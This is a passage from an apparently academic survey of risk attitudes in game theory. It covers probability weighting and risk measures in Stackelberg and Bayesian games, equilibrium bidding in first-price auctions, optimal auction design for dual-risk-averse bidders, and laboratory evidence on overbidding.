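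Sinha gives two conditions under which the follower has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the leader's commitment. One excludes ties between actions that give the follower the same payoffs in every state. The other requires a strict gain from pooling two payoffs unless they differ by a constant. Entropic risk meets this second condition, but no coherent measure does, including CVaR and mean-semideviation. In an example with mean-semideviation, the follower is indifferent between an action that yields 3/4 or 1/4 with equal chances, an action that yields a sure 3/8, and every mix of the two. The leader wants an even mix, but every nearby commitment leads the follower to choose a single action.

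Even when both conditions hold, finding a nearly optimal commitment is NP-hard. The proof uses two players with entropic risk and θ = 1, and encodes the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The result covers errors of up to about 0.000025 when payoffs are between 0 and 1, so it does not rule out fast methods for coarser approximations.

Extreme attitudes to risk can make equilibrium problems easier to solve. In a game on a graph, players move a token from node to node, some moves depend on chance, and the payoffs depend on the path or the final node. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium that gives every player a payoff within a stated range. If players maximise expected payoffs and may randomise, the problem is undecidable, even when payoffs depend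 only on the final node. If every player is either extremely averse or extremely inclined to risk, it is NP-complete, and if all are extremely inclined, it can be solved in polynomial time. Such players consider only the worst or best possible result, so the exact probabilities don't matter. The theorem does not cover moderately cautious players.

### What players can learn

Tao and Xu study players who don't know how their rivals' private types are distributed. The players repeat the same Bayesian game, see all the types after each round, and update their beliefs about the distribution. A player can apply one risk measure to her rivals' types under each candidate distribution and another to her uncertainty about which candidate is true, or she can combine both uncertainties into a single prediction and apply one measure to it.

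The two models differ even for risk-neutral players, because a player who merges the uncertainties treats her own type as further evidence about the distribution, while one who keeps them apart does not. As the rounds accumulate, both models lead to the equilibrium under the true distribution. This result assumes that players care only about the current round, that the true distribution belongs to a family they all know, and that each player's losses are sufficiently convex in her own action. The equilibrium is unique if each player's own action affects her more than her rivals' actions do.

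In Tao and Xu's model, unlike Liu's, the plan a player makes before learning her type agrees with her later choice. Tao and Xu apply the same risk measure to the rivals' types whatever the player's own type, and a separate measure to her own type. If the separate measure always falls when the loss never rises and falls with positive probability, the best plan almost surely picks the best action for each type. Liu's players start with a single measure for both uncertainties, so they have to revise it once they learn their types.

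Learning from the other players' actions is harder for players with cumulative prospect theory preferences. Even if their forecasts are calibrated, their frequencies of play need not approach the set of correlated equilibria, and Phade and Anantharam showed that better learning rules cannot always change this. Whatever the others do, an expected-utility player can choose her actions so that in the long run she has almost no regret about having played one action instead of another. She can do this using Blackwell's theory of approachability, by steering an average towards a convex set. With transformed probabilities, the set she would have to approach may not be convex, and Phade and Anantharam proved that in general she cannot guarantee reaching it.

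The no-regret method of Mazumdar and colleagues avoids this obstacle because it calculates values in each round from every player's full mixed strategy, rather than valuing a pool of observed rounds as one lottery. The method computes an equilibrium, but that does not show that people who see only each other's actions would reach one.

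## What bids and laboratory play reveal about risk attitude

Economists cannot observe a player's weighting function directly, so they work back from bids and moves to the attitudes that could have produced them. Much of this work uses sealed-bid auctions, where a cautious bidder can reduce her risk by bidding more. A higher bid makes her more likely to win but leaves her less profit if she does.

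### The equilibrium bid

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it. Suppose n bidders have independent private values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They value money linearly and have w(p) = pᵏ. If every rival bids the same fraction β of his value, a bid of b beats all n − 1 of them with probability (b/β)ⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value v earns v − b if she wins and nothing if she loses, so the effective payoff of the bid is

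```
(b/β)^(k(n − 1)) × (v − b)
```

Raising b by 1% raises the first factor by about k(n − 1)% and lowers the second by about b/(v − b)%. The two effects balance at the best bid, which is

```
b = v × k(n − 1) / (k(n − 1) + 1)
```

The fraction does not depend on β, so if everyone bids it, nobody gains by switching.

| Number of bidders | w = √p | w = p | w = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33v | 0.50v | 0.67v |
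| 3 | 0.50v | 0.67v | 0.80v |
| 5 | 0.67v | 0.80v | 0.89v |
| 10 | 0.82v | 0.90v | 0.95v |

A risk-neutral bidder with k(n − 1) rivals would bid the same amount. With one rival and w(p) = p², a bidder offers 2v/3 instead of v/2, as a risk-neutral bidder with two rivals would. The altered belief gives the right bids because a low rival bid is better for her whatever she bids.

Li, Lu and O'Keefe (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of an Auction Model with Dual Risk-Averse Bidders*, derive the equilibrium for any weighting function. If F is the distribution function of the values and there is no minimum price, the bid is

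```
b = v − ∫ w(F(s)ⁿ⁻¹) ds / w(F(v)ⁿ⁻¹)     (s from 0 to v)
```

Bids are at least as high as risk-neutral ones whenever w(p)/p rises with p. Every convex w has this property, and so do some non-convex ones.

An inverse-S function makes low-value bidders bid less than risk-neutral ones and high-value bidders bid more. With one rival and Prelec's function at α = 0.65, a bidder with a value of 0.2 offers 33% of that value, and a bidder with a value of 1 offers 53%.

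### Curved utility produces the same bids

An expected-utility bidder with u(x) = x^(1/k) chooses b to maximise (b/β)ⁿ⁻¹ × (v − b)^(1/k). Raising this to the power k leaves the best bid unchanged and gives the dual-theory bidder's effective payoff. So a bidder with square-root utility and true probabilities also offers 2v/3 against one rival. The argument works for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, trace the equivalence to a 1985 paper by James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker.

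An experimenter can tell a dual-theory bidder from a square-root bidder by paying everyone a fixed sum, win or lose. Suppose a bidder values the item at 1 and her only rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 1. Without the payment, both types bid 0.67. With a payment of 1, the dual-theory bidder still bids 0.67, but the square-root bidder bids 0.52 because the payment makes her less afraid of losing.

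Sales outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because economists don't know the bidders' values. If bids in two-bidder auctions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the bidders could be risk-neutral with values up to 1, or risk-averse with w(p) = p² and values up to 0.75. Li and colleagues prove that data with a fixed number of bidders can never distinguish these explanations. The number of bidders must vary while the distribution of values stays the same. With three bidders, the risk-neutral bidders would bid up to 0.67 and the risk-averse bidders up to 0.60.

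Li and colleagues applied this idea to US Forest Service timber sales reserved for small firms in the southern states between 1982 and 1990. Assuming a power weighting function, they estimated k at 0.809 (90% confidence interval 0.537 to 0.865) from 145 sales with two bidders and 114 with three. The firms therefore bid less than risk-neutral firms would, as if each thought its rivals weaker than they were. Li and colleagues suggest that firms are risk-seeking about large but unlikely gains.

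The same bids fit an expected-utility model with u(x) = x^1.24. Serafin Grundl and Yu Zhu had fitted a power-utility model to largely the same sales and concluded that the firms were close to risk-neutral. Because power utility and power weighting imply the same bids, the disagreement must come from the choice of sales or the estimation method. Li and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with 150 auctions of each size. When the simulated bidders were risk-neutral, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.36, so a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

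### What the seller earns and what the bidder values

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best to bid her true value v, whatever her w. If the highest rival bid is r, bidding v earns her v − r when this is positive and nothing otherwise, and no other bid earns more against any r. Her payoff from bidding v therefore stochastically dominates or equals her payoff from any other bid.

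With two bidders, uniform values and w(p) = p², the second-price auction earns the seller the expected lower value, 1/3. The first-price auction earns two-thirds of the expected higher value, 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, compared with 1/3 if the bidders were risk-neutral. In *Revenue comparisons for auctions* (2006), Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale show that first-price auctions earn more than second-price ones for a large class of risk-averse bidders, including those who don't follow expected utility.

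The cautious bidder values the two auctions equally. In the first-price auction, she earns v/3 with probability v. That probability has weight v², so her effective payoff is v³/3. In the second-price auction, her chance of earning more than x is v − x, and the integral of (v − x)² from 0 to v is also v³/3. Her average money profit is v²/3 in the first auction and v²/2 in the second, so in the first-price auction she gives up v²/6 on average for a less uncertain price. Averaging this over the bidders' values and summing over the two bidders gives the seller's extra revenue of 1/9.

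Volij (2002), in *Payoff equivalence in sealed bid auctions and the dual theory of choice*, claimed that risk-averse dual-theory bidders are indifferent among a large family of auctions that includes the standard ones. For example, in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the bidder above bids 2v³/3 and again values her position at v³/3. But Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Auctions*, found that Volij's result is not correct as stated.

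Payoff equivalence can fail when the seller compensates losers so that a bidder is equally happy to win or lose. Suppose her chance of winning is 1/2 and w(p) = p². If she understates her value slightly, winning becomes the better result and gets a weight of 1/4. If she overstates it slightly, winning becomes the worse result and gets a weight of 3/4. Bidders therefore report honestly whenever their payoff rises with their value at a rate between these two weights. With two bidders and uniform values, different payment rules can give a bidder whose value is 1 a payoff anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the highest bidder always wins. *Payoff equivalence in sealed bid auctions and the dual theory of choice* (2025) corrects the earlier claim and shows that equivalence holds for a family of auctions.

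*Optimal Auctions* (2022), the published version of the Gershkov paper, covers preferences for which adding a constant to every payment, or multiplying every payment by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, as in the dual theory. If such bidders are risk-averse, the revenue-maximising auction fully insures them, so each bidder's payoff depends only on her own value. In the example with two bidders, a winner with value v pays v − v³/3 and a loser with value v receives v³/3. Each bidder is as well off as in the first-price auction, but the seller earns 1/2 instead of 4/9, an increase of 12.5%.

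The seller can earn about 0.503 in this example by sometimes keeping the object when both values are below 1/2, although an earlier version, *Optimal Auctions for Dual Risk Averse Bidders* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2020), gives 1/2 as the maximum. The paper's condition for always selling to the highest bidder fails for low values when there are only two bidders.

The case of a single buyer shows why a seller might withhold the object. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. If the buyer's weighting function is w(p) = p², the seller can earn about 0.275 by charging 0.549 to a buyer whose value is above 2/3. A buyer with a lower value v gets the object with probability v/(2(1 − v)) and compensation if she does not get it. The compensation insures her only if she reports her value honestly. A buyer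 with a higher value who imitated her would face a gamble, so the seller can charge high-value buyers more.

Full insurance earns the seller less when bidders' risk aversion comes from smooth, curved utility, which makes people almost neutral towards small risks. Gershkov and colleagues show that full insurance then never earns more than the best second-price auction, provided the bidders are alike and their values satisfy a standard regularity condition. The best auction design can therefore differ between two groups that bid identically in a first-price auction.

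Gershkov and colleagues find that, under a similar condition, a first-price auction is best when the seller cannot compensate losers and can sell only to the highest bidder. With w(p) = p², uniform values and at least three bidders, the best minimum price is zero, compared with 1/2 for risk-neutral bidders. These results may explain why sellers often use first-price auctions, although legal limits and tight budgets may also stop them from paying losers.

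### Overbidding in the laboratory

Subjects in first-price auction experiments usually bid more than risk-neutral equilibrium predicts. Experimenters assign the values themselves, so they can compare each bid directly with the prediction. But a moderate overbid costs little. Suppose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a risk-neutral bidder with value v faces one rival, who bids half his value. If she bids 2v/3 instead of v/2, her average profit falls by only 11% for values up to 0.75. Such an overbid could therefore come from risk aversion or from inattention to small losses.

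Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, varied the cost of overbidding across two treatments. Subjects overbid in both, and more often where it cost less, as we would expect if they made noisy choices that favoured better bids.

A model with one parameter for noise and one for risk aversion closely matched both the average bids and their distribution. Goeree and colleagues also tried a weighting function w in place of curved utility, and the estimates gave essentially the same model. Gershkov and colleagues interpret these estimates as support for a quadratic w, which in a first-price auction is equivalent to square-root utility. Goeree and colleagues also tested a model in which subjects simply enjoy winning, which fitted reasonably well but significantly worse than risk aversion.

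Haruvy and colleagues designed an auction to separate curved utility from inverse-S weighting. They recruited 257 people online and kept 208, after excluding those who gave the same answer throughout or chose a dominated action. Each subject had a value between 226 and 500 and bid against a computer, knowing that its bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to a ceiling. The ceiling was 300 in one auction and either 400 or 500 in the other.

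A risk-neutral subject bids halfway between 100 and her value. This bid is never more than 300, so the ceiling does not affect it. A subject with square-root utility and a value of 500 would bid 367 under a high ceiling but only 300 under the low one, where 300 is enough to win. A subject whose w is inverse-S-shaped bids more under the low ceiling for some values, because each bid then has a higher chance of winning and her w is steep near certainty.

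The design cannot separate power utility from power weighting. With w(p) = pᵏ, a 1% increase in the chance of winning always raises the weight on that chance by about k%, so lowering the ceiling changes a bid only by capping it.

The table shows how subjects' bids changed between the auctions, for three of the six values. Each row adds up to 100%.

| Value | Same bid in both | Pattern of inverse-S weighting | Pattern of curved utility | Neither pattern |
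|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 | 52% | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| 364 | 31% | 22% | 3% | 44% |
| 500 | 20% | 7% | 30% | 43% |

Most of the bids in the last column were lower under the low ceiling without reaching 300, which is inconsistent with both theories. If up to two of a subject's six pairs may violate a theory, 43 subjects fit curved utility and 65 fit inverse-S weighting, including 21 who fit both. But 102 subjects fit neither theory and did not keep their bids constant. Most of these 102 bid at least as much when their value was higher, so they did not choose at random. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the low ceiling acted as an anchor and pulled bids down. If so, the change in ceiling, which was meant to reveal the weighting function, also changed how people thought about the auction.

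### Matrix games with stated beliefs

In generalised matching pennies, as in the first-price auction, power weighting and power utility can lead to the same choices, because each action pays either one positive amount or nothing. Suppose Player 1 gets X if she plays Up against Left, 20 if she plays Down against Right, and otherwise nothing. Player 2 gets 20 whenever Player 1 gets nothing. When X is 80, a risk-neutral Player 1 switches from Down to Up when the chance of Left, q, passes 20%. With w(p) = p², she switches when 80q² = 20(1 − q)², which gives a q of about 33%. She switches at the same point with square-root utility and no probability weighting.

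In a 2003 study of games of this kind, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey combined noisy choice with a utility function applied to the payoffs. We cannot tell from risk attitudes estimated this way whether subjects transform money or probabilities. Such a model also assumes that subjects correctly anticipate how often their opponents choose each action, so a wrong belief can be mistaken for an attitude to risk.

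Friedman and Ward's *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (2019) reports an experiment that asked subjects for their beliefs as well as their actions. Subjects kept the role of Player 1 or Player 2 throughout and played the game above several times for each of six values of X, without feedback.

Player 1's beliefs about Player 2 were roughly right, though a little too close to 50–50. Player 2 expected Up far too often when X was large and Down far too often when it was small, while Player 1 played the two about equally often. Friedman and Ward conclude that the player with the lopsided payoffs thinks harder about her opponent. Player 2 always receives either 20 or nothing, so no utility function or weighting function could change which action is best for her given her belief. Her departures from equilibrium must therefore come from wrong beliefs and noise.

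For each game, Friedman and Ward found a range of beliefs for which Player 1 chose the action with the lower expected payoff more often than not. Concave utility predicts such a range, which runs from 20% to 33% for square-root utility when X is 80. But the subjects earned points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize. An expected-utility player would therefore maximise the average number of points, as would a player who applied any increasing w to her total chance of the prize. Subjects seem to have treated points like money, so that the first few counted for more than later ones. Neither theory of risk attitude predicts this curvature, at least for players who reduce the whole game to one chance of winning.

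Friedman and Ward measured how much each kind of error mattered by calculating what subjects would have done if they had made only that kind. Perfect best responses to the stated beliefs came closer to Player 2's actual behaviour, and noisy responses to correct beliefs came closer to Player 1's. Both calculations differed considerably from the data, so a model needs both errors.

### Other reasons to bid high

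Several motives unrelated to risk can produce the bid of 2v/3. Suppose a losing bidder regrets the profit she could have made by just beating the winning bid, and gives this regret a weight of λ. With one rival and uniform values, she bids v(1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which is 2v/3 when λ = 1. A spiteful bidder who loses one unit of satisfaction for every unit of her rival's profit also bids 2v/3.

| Explanation | Equilibrium bid, one rival | What would separate it from caution |
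|---|---|---|
| w = p² or square-root utility | 2v/3 | |
| Regret about losing, λ = 1 | 2v/3 | Not telling losers the winning bid |
| Spite, one unit per unit | 2v/3 | A computer as the rival |
| Enjoyment J of winning | v/2 + J | Bids at low values |
| Believing one has two rivals | 2v/3 | Feedback about the chance of winning |
| Noise alone | spread around v/2 | Changing the cost of errors |

A second-price auction can also separate spite from caution. A cautious bidder still bids her value, but a spiteful one bids above it because a higher losing bid makes the winner pay more.

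The evidence against a pure love of winning is fairly direct. Such a motive would raise bids by the same amount at every value, and Goeree and colleagues found that it fitted worse. Armantier and Treich's feedback experiment gives good support for mistaken beliefs, although the feedback may also have taught the bidders about the auction in other ways. Bidders have wrong beliefs in other kinds of auction too. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* reports an experiment in which the object is worth the same to every bidder. The bidders overbid when they had low signals and bid close to the object's value when they had high ones. A model of noisy choice matched this pattern better when it also allowed for wrong beliefs.

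Noise explains why people overbid less when overbidding costs them more, but noise alone does not explain why they bid too high when overbidding and underbidding are equally costly. Risk aversion could explain this, but so could regret or spite, and a good fit to bids from first-price auctions cannot establish which of these is at work. Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which combines risk aversion with noise, has the same problem when researchers fit it to data from one kind of game.

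### From lottery choices to games

If a weighting function describes a stable attitude to risk, a function measured with lotteries should predict behaviour in games. However, the average functions differ between settings. A 10% chance of a gain has a weight of 19% under Tversky and Kahneman's function for lottery choices, 16% under the function that Li and colleagues estimated for timber firms, and 1% under the quadratic function that fits laboratory auctions. The subjects, stakes and methods also differ between these studies, so the comparison is not a clean test. But with linear utility, the standard inverse-S function from lottery experiments predicts underbidding at low values, instead of the usual overbidding.

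Haruvy and colleagues could make the comparison for individuals because each of their subjects also chose between safer and riskier lotteries. A subject's caution in the lotteries did not significantly predict which pattern her bids followed. This test concerned the effect of the ceiling, so it does not show whether cautious people bid more in general. The stakes were also very low, since 100 points were worth 10 cents and the computer selected only one auction for payment.

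Measurements of individual risk attitudes are noisy. Richard (2022), in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, estimated w and u together for 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova. Each made 70 choices between lotteries that paid up to about a week's average wage, and one subject in three had a chance to play a chosen lottery for money. When asked the same question twice, subjects gave the same answer only about 70% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's more frequent choice could be right up to 82% of the time, though Richard treats 70% as the highest accuracy any model could reach.

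Richard found that people differed in their weighting functions but not in their utility functions. A model with one utility function for everyone predicted choices as well as a model with a separate one for each person, but using one weighting function for everyone made the predictions much worse. Most of the variation was in the height of the weighting function w, which reflects how optimistic a person is overall. This supports attributing differences in caution between players to w, and suggests that a one-parameter inverse-S function is a poor choice for modelling individuals because it ties the height of the curve to its shape.

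Some evidence suggests that risk attitudes are stable outside games. Gershkov and colleagues cite work by Levon Barseghyan and others on households that bought both car and home insurance. A single expected-utility preference could not explain both choices for more than three-quarters of the households, but a stable dual-theory or rank-dependent preference could for most of them. Unlike insurance choices, however, bids also depend on beliefs about opponents.

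Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, study what a stable preference across games must look like. They assume that players choose an action less often than one whose payoffs dominate it, and that when people play two unrelated games at once, treating each game separately is one acceptable prediction. They prove that players must then use the same rule in every game to assign each action a single value. The rule must be additive, so the value of two independent lotteries together is the sum of their separate values.

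Most weighting functions violate this condition. With w(p) = p², an even chance of 1 or nothing is worth 0.25, but two such independent gambles together are worth 0.625 instead of 0.5. The only dual-theory values that satisfy the condition are weighted averages of the worst payoff, the best payoff and the mean, as in Eichberger and Kelsey's formula. A player with any other w may want to choose differently when playing two games together than when playing each alone. This matters in the laboratory, where subjects usually play many games in one session. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by James Bland in which most subjects treated the games separately even when this was not the best way to play.
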